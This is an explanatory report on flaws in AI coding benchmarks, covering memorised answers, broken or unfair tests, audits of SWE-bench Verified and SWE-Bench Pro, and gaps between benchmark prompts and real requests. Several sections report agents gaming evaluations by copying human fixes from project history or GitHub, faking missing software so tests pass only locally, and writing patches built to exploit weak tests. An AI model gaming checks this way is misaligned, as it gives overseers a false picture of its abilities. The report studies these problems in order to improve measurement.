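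The task sympy-18199 has an underspecified prompt. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

A programmer could fix this by adding 0 to the results in such cases. But the pull request also resolved two other issues, and its description says that it made the function work for composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the system receives only the one about the missing 0 and cannot infer the other requirements from it. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

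### What models remembered

Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, where the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model included it in its solution. It had learned about the later version from public material such as Django's release notes, so it didn't need to have seen the benchmark.

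OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically, using GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns to elicit details from each model. Another model rated how much new information each reply contained, and a further check excluded cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced specific details of at least some tasks.

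The published examples vary in what they prove. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash returned the substance of the issue and the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Both could only have come from training.

GPT-5.2 received part of the description of another Django task and wrote the key line of the reference solution, `if username is None or password is None`, word for word. OpenAI describes this as the exact patch, but the reference solution puts the line after a step that lets people log in with something other than a username, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before that step, so those people could no longer log in.

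Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy code and the comment above them from memory. The reference solution for that task only deletes those lines. Claude's recall shows that it knew Astropy's code well, but it gives Claude little advantage in fixing the problem because an agent would find the lines in the project.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to a model a piece at a time and note anything the model added that it hadn't yet been given. Every model tested showed some task-specific knowledge on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

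Recall of this kind shows that a model has encountered the material, but not how many tasks it would have failed otherwise, since a model that has memorized a fix might also be able to work it out. Measuring the effect on scores requires a comparison with equally hard but less familiar tasks.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench tasks. They gave models only an issue and the name of its project, and asked which file needed changing. The best accuracy was 76% on Verified and 53% on 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. They also deleted the functions that each fix changes and had models rewrite them without being told their names or inputs. On SWE-bench tasks, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the original, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

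A programmer who knows Django well could also guess which file handles usernames. The comparison projects are just as public, so general familiarity should have helped there too. Memorisation of SWE-bench is therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, though some of those projects may have layouts that are harder to guess. Agents also receive the whole project and can search for the file, so knowing its name in advance saves them effort more than it helps them fix the problem.

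*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports results on new issues from SWE-bench's own projects and from other projects. The best agent resolved 22.96% of the issues from SWE-bench's projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller. This suggests that agents benefit from knowing a project even when the issue is new. However, only 216 tasks came from SWE-bench's projects, so the four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

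### Disguised projects

Chen and colleagues provided the best evidence on scores by disguising the projects themselves. They changed four things:

- They reworded the issue.
- They replaced the project's own names for files, classes and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and a translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names.
- They changed the order of functions within files.
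- They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same, bug included.

The researchers ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten projects to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. Each model then attempted the original tasks and three disguised versions.

| Model | Original | Only names changed | Fully disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
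| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini lost the most, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked answers. The other models lost 6.0 to 11.2 points on the full set. Changing the names caused most of the losses. Rewording the issue had almost no effect, so the models' scores didn't depend on recognising its text.

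The agents also had to search much more. In one Django task, an agent went almost straight to the faulty file in the original project and finished in 37 steps, but it needed 217 steps to submit the same patch in the disguised version.

Replacing names can also make code harder for anyone to understand. Changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example, removes the hint that the code deals with a set of database queries. To check whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, the researchers tried it on 110 new issues from March 2026, created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. That is only 19 tasks, and a proportional loss as large as the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it. The number of steps is more convincing evidence, since it rose by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the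 new issues.

Strict tests may account for some of the drop. If a test requires an unstated name such as `get_annotation`, an agent that follows the disguised project's conventions is likely to choose a different one. The translator may not convert a name that the agent invented.

The experiment shows that familiarity with these projects raises scores by several points, but it doesn't separate memory of particular fixes from the kind of project knowledge that also helps long-time Django contributors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still resolved two thirds of the disguised tasks, so most of its success didn't depend on recognising the code.

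### How models passed 90%

OpenAI's reviewers faulted 82 tasks. If all of them had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 96.0%, failing about 20 tasks, so it passed at least 62 of the 82.

Memorisation explains some of these successes. GPT-5.2's use of `edit_only` is a clear example, and newer models have probably seen at least as much public code. But developers' own checks suggest that memorisation doesn't explain most of the recent progress. Anthropic removed problems that looked memorised from its results for Claude Mythos Preview, which at its standard setting meant removing 8 to 15% of the problems. The model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 13 points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Such a screen could easily miss cases where a model remembers only a parameter's name and writes the rest of the code itself, which is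 all that the `edit_only` task required.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it also reported that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held without the suspect tasks. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic didn't identify those tasks or give the score without them. The objection is fair, since outsiders can't check how much the score itself would fall.

Models can also guess unstated requirements. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might come up with the name `get_annotation`, which follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, a name the pylint tests import from the same file. On the SymPy task, a model could pass the extra tests by extending the function further than the user asked, and the agents that Wang and colleagues studied often added behaviour of their own.

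The reviewers also probably overestimated how hard the tasks were. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. Epoch AI's lower count also suggests this. If only 25 tasks were invalid, a score of 96% would hardly be surprising. The pylint and SymPy tests require details that the issues omit, which makes them unfair but not impossible to pass.

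Overestimated difficulty probably explains the most, and good guesses and memorisation explain the rest. Measuring each factor's share more exactly would require the newer models' results on each of the 82 tasks and a test of what they remember about each one. In any case, passing one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill, because the result depends on knowing or guessing something the user never wrote. A lead of a few points near the top of the leaderboard could come entirely from such tasks.

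OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores when it published the audit, and urged other developers to do the same. It argued that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data. This was a good reason to stop using Verified to compare the leading models, but it does not fully explain their progress. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare methods that run on the same model, as *Know Before Fix* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. Leaked answers matter less in these comparisons because the model's training data is the same for every method.

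OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI had not yet audited SWE-Bench Pro's tests in the same way.

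## SWE-Bench Pro and tasks written from scratch, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro. It had longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, more programming languages and code that models were less likely to have trained on. OpenAI recommended it as the successor to SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July because it found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then another company, Datacurve, had released DeepSWE, a benchmark with newly written tasks.

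### Larger changes and less familiar code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. For their own benchmark, they accepted only tasks whose reference solution changes at least ten lines. The average solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each project supplies roughly 50 to 100 tasks, so no project makes up as large a share of the benchmark as Django does of SWE-bench.

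The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public, with copyleft licences | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public, with copyleft licences | Scale keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Scale publishes only the scores |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires people who distribute software based on the licensed code to share their own source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on such code. But the licence is only a deterrent, since the code is still on the public web, and keeping code private is much better protection against training. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the SWE-Bench Pro score with a warning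 that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reserves a held-out set for internal use and future analysis, and its results will not appear on the public leaderboards. The set contains the same kind of work as the public tasks but from other projects, so it could show whether models have become too specialised to the public tasks.

### The requirements list

SWE-Bench Pro builds each task from two consecutive commits, where the second fixes a bug or adds a feature and makes new tests pass, whereas SWE-bench starts from an issue that a user wrote. Commit messages are often too short to use as instructions, so people combined them with any related issue or pull request and rewrote the result as a problem statement. They then added a list of requirements and, where the tests call new functions or classes, an *interface* that gives their names.

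One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. Its import service looks up missing details about books on Amazon and ISBNdb, and the problem statement asks for Google Books as a fallback. A programmer could add this in many ways, but the requirements settle most of the choices:

- The new function must be called `stage_from_google_books`, in the file `scripts/affiliate_server.py`.
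- The service may try Google Books only for 13-digit book numbers that Amazon can't find, and only if the request has two particular options switched on.
- If Google returns more than one book, the program must log a warning and save nothing.

The people who wrote these lists worked from the tests. Like the skeletons in ClassEval, the lists settle many of the design decisions in advance, so that the specification matches the tests.

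To measure how much this helped, Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interfaces. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. This must explain part of it, since an agent can't be expected to guess the name `stage_from_google_books`. But the list also identifies the files to edit and divides the work into steps, which would help even if the tests accepted every valid solution. Deng and colleagues also say that agents should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

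### From 23% to 80%

Scale AI's 2025 launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reported that the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks, compared with over 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Much of that difference came from limits on the agents. In the early runs, an agent had to stop after 50 turns (a turn is one action and its result) or $2 of spending. Scale later reran the public tests with a limit of 250 turns and no spending limit.

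| Model | Public set, limited | Public set, 250 turns | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | not reported | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | not reported | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | not reported | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | not reported | 3.6% |

Sonnet 4's score more than doubled and passed GPT-5's. In the limited runs, GPT-5 submitted no patch in nearly three quarters of its failures. The launch scores therefore partly measured how quickly an agent worked.

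All six results are lower on the commercial set. Scale reported several of the same commercial scores at launch, so they are best compared with the limited public runs. Scale interpreted the drop as a sign that models generalise less well to code they have never seen. Memorisation could explain some of it, but the startups' projects may also be harder or worse documented. The commercial set has only 276 tasks, so Opus 4.1's five-point drop could be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Newer models show a gap of about the same size. The software vendor Morph lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as first on both of Scale's leaderboards in October 2026, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set.

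OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at medium effort under the 50-turn limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% without the tight limits, and the rise from that score is 37 points instead of 57. That is still a large improvement, but some of it came from agents that looked up the answers.

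### Answers within the agent's reach

One weakness of benchmarks built from past changes is that the correct change already exists. Some copies of the SWE-Bench Pro projects included later commit history, and agents sometimes found the human fix there. Agents with internet access could also find it online.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An automated review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 63% of the successful ones as cases where the agent had retrieved the fix, more often from the web than from the project's history. When the history was sealed and internet access was restricted, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

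If the reviewer was right, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answer to about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do this, so it could solve most of those tasks itself. A later experiment had a similar result. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

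The 14 points may overstate how much help Opus 4.8 needed. Some tests require a detail missing from the instructions. The original fix passes these tests, but an agent's own correct solution may fail them, so blocking access to the original fixes also exposes agents to more unfair grades.

Cursor has a commercial interest here because it promotes its own benchmark built on private code, but it published a result in which its own model lost more than any other.

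### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026 Datacurve published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's grading while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 tasks, then had a language model judge whether each of the 900 patches was correct. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

If these rates applied to the whole benchmark, and c were the share of a system's patches that are correct, its score would be

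score = 0.76c + 0.085(1 − c)

| Share of patches that are correct | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 76% |

Weak systems would score too high and strong ones too low, so the measured gap between any two systems would be about a third smaller than the real one. The errors would cancel out at a score of about 26%, close to the best score at launch, so a benchmark with these faults could have looked accurate in 2025.

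The last row of the table also shows that the rates can't hold for every model. At those rates, even a perfect system would score only 76%, and published scores were already higher. Copied answers are one possible explanation. The 30 tasks, about 4% of the public set, may also have been worse than average, and the judge may have approved some patches that the tests rightly rejected. Datacurve stood to gain from a poor result, but OpenAI soon reached a similar conclusion in a much larger audit.

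### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published its audit on 8 July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which often shows whether a vague instruction has an obvious meaning in that project. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision on each task. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

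In the second review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before they could consult the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's figure of about 30% is a rounded middle value between the two reviews' results.

The faults fell into the four groups described in the first section: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a misleading prompt in an Open Library task. The description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

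For the types of fault that the agents had identified, the engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. A filter can easily miss weak tests, since the attempts they wrongly accept look like ordinary successes.

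This audit supports a firmer estimate for the whole benchmark than the February audit of Verified did. In February OpenAI examined only tasks that its model kept failing, whereas this time it applied the filter to the entire public set. But outsiders can't check the individual decisions, because OpenAI didn't publish its labels for each task.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It hoped that experienced developers would write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

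### Why 30% broken doesn't mean a limit of 70%

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass, because low-coverage tests accept incomplete patches. By the agents' count, this was the main problem in about 30 of the 200 broken tasks.

If the other 170 tasks had all been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 76.7%. The best published score was 80.3%, so the system that achieved it must have passed at least 26 of those tasks. As on Verified, a system can guess or remember an unstated requirement, and on SWE-Bench Pro some systems could also copy the original fix.

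With the answers blocked, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, below that 76.7% line. This fits the idea that copying had helped it pass unfair tests, but doesn't prove it, because Jain did not report which tasks the model no longer solved.

### A repaired SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised public set in the autumn of 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Automated reviews flagged suspicious tasks, including some that a strong agent had failed with a reasonable patch. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the reported problems.

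| Main problem | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading set-up or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the benchmark, over twice OpenAI's estimate. But most of the 228 repairs to the grading set-up were changes to scripts, such as running only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. For many of these tasks, the original scripts may already have graded most patches correctly. In 141 tasks, or 19%, the tests required something the task didn't state.

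One of those came from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems. The agent had to make Vuls list the applications on a Mac. When Vuls couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required it to use the folder name without its ending, so `Sample.app` would become `Sample`. The instructions didn't mention removing the ending, and every system failed. After the engineers added that, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the task.

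The engineers had to state in the instructions every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, without revealing how the reference solution worked. If a test itself was at fault, they nearly always discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the edited instructions, and it had to pass the hidden tests.

This procedure shows that the instructions contain enough information to pass the tests, but not that the tests check what the project's users wanted. The original contributor wrote the tests, and the engineers changed the instructions to fit them.

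Dan and colleagues also blocked access to outside answers and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy mattered because some agents had created fake versions of missing software outside the patch, so the tests passed only on the agent's own machine.

They also chose 51 harder tasks, called the Hard split, mostly because at least two of five families of models had failed them.

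| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so most of the failures that strong models still had on the original version probably came from faults in the benchmark. The added details made some tasks easier, though, and the reviewers looked for faults using failures from Opus 5 and one other model, which may have helped Opus 5 slightly. The public fixes are also older than these models, so the models may have learned them in training, and blocking the internet during the test doesn't change that.

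Dan and colleagues tested three open models with three harnesses. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points across the harnesses, while Inkling's varied by 7.5. The choice of harness had a larger effect on the amount of text used. Kimi K3 used twice as much per solved task with one harness as with another.

The repairs removed unfair failures more thoroughly than false successes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the 642 tasks and found wrong patches that pass the tests on 23 of them. Those patches were designed to exploit gaps in the tests, so the result doesn't mean that 23% of ordinary successes are wrong.

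### DeepSWE

Datacurve released DeepSWE on 26 May 2026. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Datacurve commissioned new tasks and never submitted their solutions to the projects, so an agent can't find the answer in a project's history. According to a summary of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026), the median project supplies one task, so familiarity with a few projects helps less than it does on SWE-Bench Pro.

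People also wrote the graders specifically for these tasks. According to Epoch AI, each grader checks what the program visibly does and doesn't require a particular implementation. In the Pylint task from the previous section, such a grader could run the diagram program and check that the type appears, without importing a function called `get_annotation`. The instructions would still have to specify what the text in the diagram should look like, or the grader would have to accept several versions. Checking behaviour therefore prevents one common kind of overly strict test but doesn't fix vague instructions. It also doesn't assess whether the code is readable or suits the project, which FrontierCode, another 2026 benchmark, tries to measure.

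Early scores on DeepSWE were low and widely spread. Datacurve's leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 28%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8%. On Scale's public leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro, also with the simple harness mini-swe-agent, Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.1%. The gap between these two models was about 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 18 on DeepSWE. The new tasks may separate models better because they are harder, because no model has seen the answers or because the graders make fewer mistakes, but the scores alone can't show which matters most.

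In mid-June Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from project histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro part of the index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Jain had found that GPT models' scores generally fell less than those of the newest Claude models when the answers were blocked, so copying by competitors may explain some of the change in rank.

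DeepSWE still distinguishes between systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page has results for 68 systems and lists the benchmark as not saturated. This may change, because Datacurve has published the tasks with their reference solutions, and developers could train later models on them.

### When the reference solution fails

Within days of the release, the blogger kimjune011 (2026) ran a basic check for *Auditing DeepSWE*, testing whether the benchmark's reference solutions passed their own graders. All 113 failed at first because the cloud machine the blogger had set up was missing a component. After the blogger installed it, 109 passed. The other four failed again when run separately.

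A faulty solution, an unreliable test or a change in outside software could explain the four failures, and the blogger did not determine which. The four tasks make up 3.5% of the benchmark, so they would lower a score by at most 3.5 points even if no system could pass them. The failures matter more as a sign of how carefully Datacurve checked the tasks before release, because the whole check took under an hour and cost less than a dollar. Dan and colleagues did run this check on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Every reference solution passed, and an empty patch failed every task.

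kimjune011 also questioned Datacurve's claim that its simple harness does as well as or better than the companies' own. The evidence was one run per combination on ten tasks, which is far too little to establish such a claim. For the claim that all the tasks are original, the blogger looked for one of them in its project's code and discussions and found no trace of it. This is encouraging, but it leaves 112 unchecked.

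### Private code and audit trails

Using code that has never been public avoids both memorisation and copied fixes. Scale's commercial set and the benchmark Real-SWE use private code, and Cursor has its own private benchmark, CursorBench. But outsiders can't inspect these tasks for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. Scale's commercial tasks may well have similar faults, because they came from the same process as the public ones.

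AI companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to assess. Ganhotra cites the GPT-5.5 announcement, in which OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain what the tasks were or how they were checked.

In an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, how they limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The rule would also apply to companies' internal tests.

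Labels showing which tasks were faulty would have helped with both of OpenAI's audits. OpenAI published overall percentages for Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but a company that had already reported a score couldn't exclude the faulty tasks and recalculate it. With the labels, the company could have done this in minutes, and researchers could have checked how many of the supposedly broken tasks the newest models had passed.

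Publishing a full list of unstated requirements would also show developers of future models how to pass the tests. That matters less for a benchmark that is already public and will soon be replaced. For private code, a company could instead let an independent reviewer examine a sample of the tasks and publish how often the tests rejected correct patches or accepted wrong ones. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer rely entirely on the company advertising the score.

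## How benchmark prompts differ from what users want, 2022 to 2026

Coding benchmarks vary widely in how much they tell the system, and each leaves out different things.

| Benchmark | What the system receives | What the tests check | What the text can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | A signature and docstring, usually with examples | The values that one function returns | Unusual inputs, such as negative numbers in `add_elements` |
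| MBPP | One sentence and all three tests | The same three cases | Everything those cases don't cover |
| ClassEval | A class skeleton with a signature and docstring for every method | Returned values and stored data, for single methods and sequences of calls | Some error cases, such as buying a product the machine never stocked |
| SWE-bench | An issue and the whole repository | The behaviour that the original fix changed, and existing behaviour nearby | The correct behaviour, and sometimes a name or wording that the tests require |
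| SWE-Bench Pro | A problem statement, a list of requirements, the names of new functions and the repository | The same as SWE-bench | In about 19% of tasks, something that the tests require |

These prompts can include details that a user would leave out, or omit details that the tests require. Hardly anyone who wanted Open Library to look up books on Google would specify the new function's name and file, as the SWE-Bench Pro task does. The Pylint issue, on the other hand, never mentions `get_annotation`, which its tests require. Shortening a prompt to make it realistic can remove a required detail, because the tests stay the same.

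### What people type to coding agents

*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, uses patterns from real developers' conversations to rewrite benchmark issues as chat-style requests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out that this rewriting changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether missing information or new wording caused a change in score. They designed their experiment to separate the two.

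They started with *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first message of each session and kept the 718 that a person had written and that asked for a programming task. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of these messages, and of 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, into several kinds of information. For a bug in the school's grading software, they might look like this:

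| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem | The median is wrong for a class with an even number of pupils |
| Desired behaviour | It should be halfway between the two middle marks |
| Steps to reproduce | Enter 1, 3, 5 and 7, then ask for the median |
| Environment | Version 2.1 on Windows |
| Anything else | A link to a similar complaint |

A request for a new feature has three kinds: the request itself, the motivation for it, and anything else.

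Of the real messages, 88% contained only the problem or request, sometimes with something from the "anything else" category, against 7% of the benchmark prompts. About 5% of the real messages stated the desired behaviour or the motivation. The real messages averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four benchmarks, so they differed from the benchmark prompts more in content than in length.

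Kim and colleagues then selected 381 benchmark tasks whose prompts contained every kind of information. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences by kind and rewrote them in a casual style, leaving code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The researchers could then build prompts with any combination of these kinds while keeping the task and tests the same. In the realistic version, about three quarters of the prompts contained only the problem or request, and the rest added something from "anything else". Seven models attempted both versions three times with the same simple harness.

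| Model | Original prompts | Realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

Every model did worse, by an average of 6.4 points overall, 9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it finished only half a point, or about two tasks, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. The paper reports that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points, but the scores in its table give 1.5. The experiment didn't include the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a sparse request means.

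Kim and colleagues also tested four of the models with one kind of information removed at a time. Casual wording by itself made no significant difference. For bug fixes, removing the environment, the steps to reproduce and the "anything else" category together lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the effect was significant for only one model.

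The 8-point loss probably has two causes. Without a description of the desired behaviour, an agent may misunderstand the problem or choose another reasonable behaviour that the tests reject. A real user who got 5 as the median of 1, 3, 5 and 7 would reply that she wanted 4. Such corrections are common. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users pushed back against the agent's work in nearly every other turn. A test that ends after one message counts the first misunderstanding as a failure, though a user may be able to correct it with one more message.

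### Feature requests with and without signatures

Deciding what to tell the system is harder for new features, because tests often have to call functions that don't exist yet. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares three benchmarks that handle this differently.

| Benchmark | Tasks studied | Source of the tasks | Signatures in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
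| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Pull requests that add functions or classes | Yes, with docstrings |
| FeatBench | 156 | Pull requests that change existing functions but don't add or delete any | No |
| FeatureBench | 200 | Working projects with at least 100 lines removed, which the system must replace | Yes, for most tasks |

FeatBench can fairly withhold function signatures because its reference solutions add no functions, so the tests have no new function names to call. Some requirements can still be hidden, because a change to an existing function can add a parameter, as in the Django task with `edit_only`. This restriction also excludes features that need new functions, which include many of the larger ones.

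Shayanfar and colleagues examined the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved. On FeatBench, its patches typically changed more files, lines and functions than the reference solutions. On FEA-Bench they were about the same size, as one would expect if signatures narrow the choices. But the benchmarks also use different projects and kinds of change, and the researchers didn't try the same tasks with and without signatures. The closest experiment to that is on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5's score fell by two thirds without the requirements and interfaces.

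On FeatureBench, Opus 4.6's patches were smaller than the reference solutions. A third of the reference lines are comments and docstrings, which an agent doesn't need to restore to pass the tests. Omitting them can't explain why the patches also changed fewer files and functions, so some of the tests may have accepted incomplete work.

Which benchmark is more realistic depends on who will use the agent. Some engineers design a function's interface before handing the work to an agent, so a prompt with signatures is normal for them. If a team gives its agent only what customers asked for, a benchmark with signatures leaves out design work that the agent will have to do.

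### Whether models ask about gaps

*HumanEvalComm* tested whether models ask what a vague request means, as a programmer can. Two software engineers altered the 164 HumanEval prompts to make them ambiguous, inconsistent, incomplete or some combination of these, producing 762 new prompts. The model could reply with either code or questions. If it asked questions, another language model answered them, and the first model then wrote its program.

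| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, altered | Replies with questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.8% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 71.8% | 45.7% | 30.8% |
| ChatGPT | 65.6% | 31.3% | 14.2% |
| CodeLlama | 29.9% | 19.4% | 10.2% |

The models usually wrote code without asking questions, which wasn't always a mistake. One original task is to return a list "with elements incremented by 1". The ambiguous version replaces "1" with "a number", but its examples still show 1, 2, 3 becoming 2, 3, 4, so a sensible programmer would add 1 without asking. The incomplete version has no number and no examples, but "increment" usually means "add 1". The low rates of asking therefore overstate how often the models missed a real gap.

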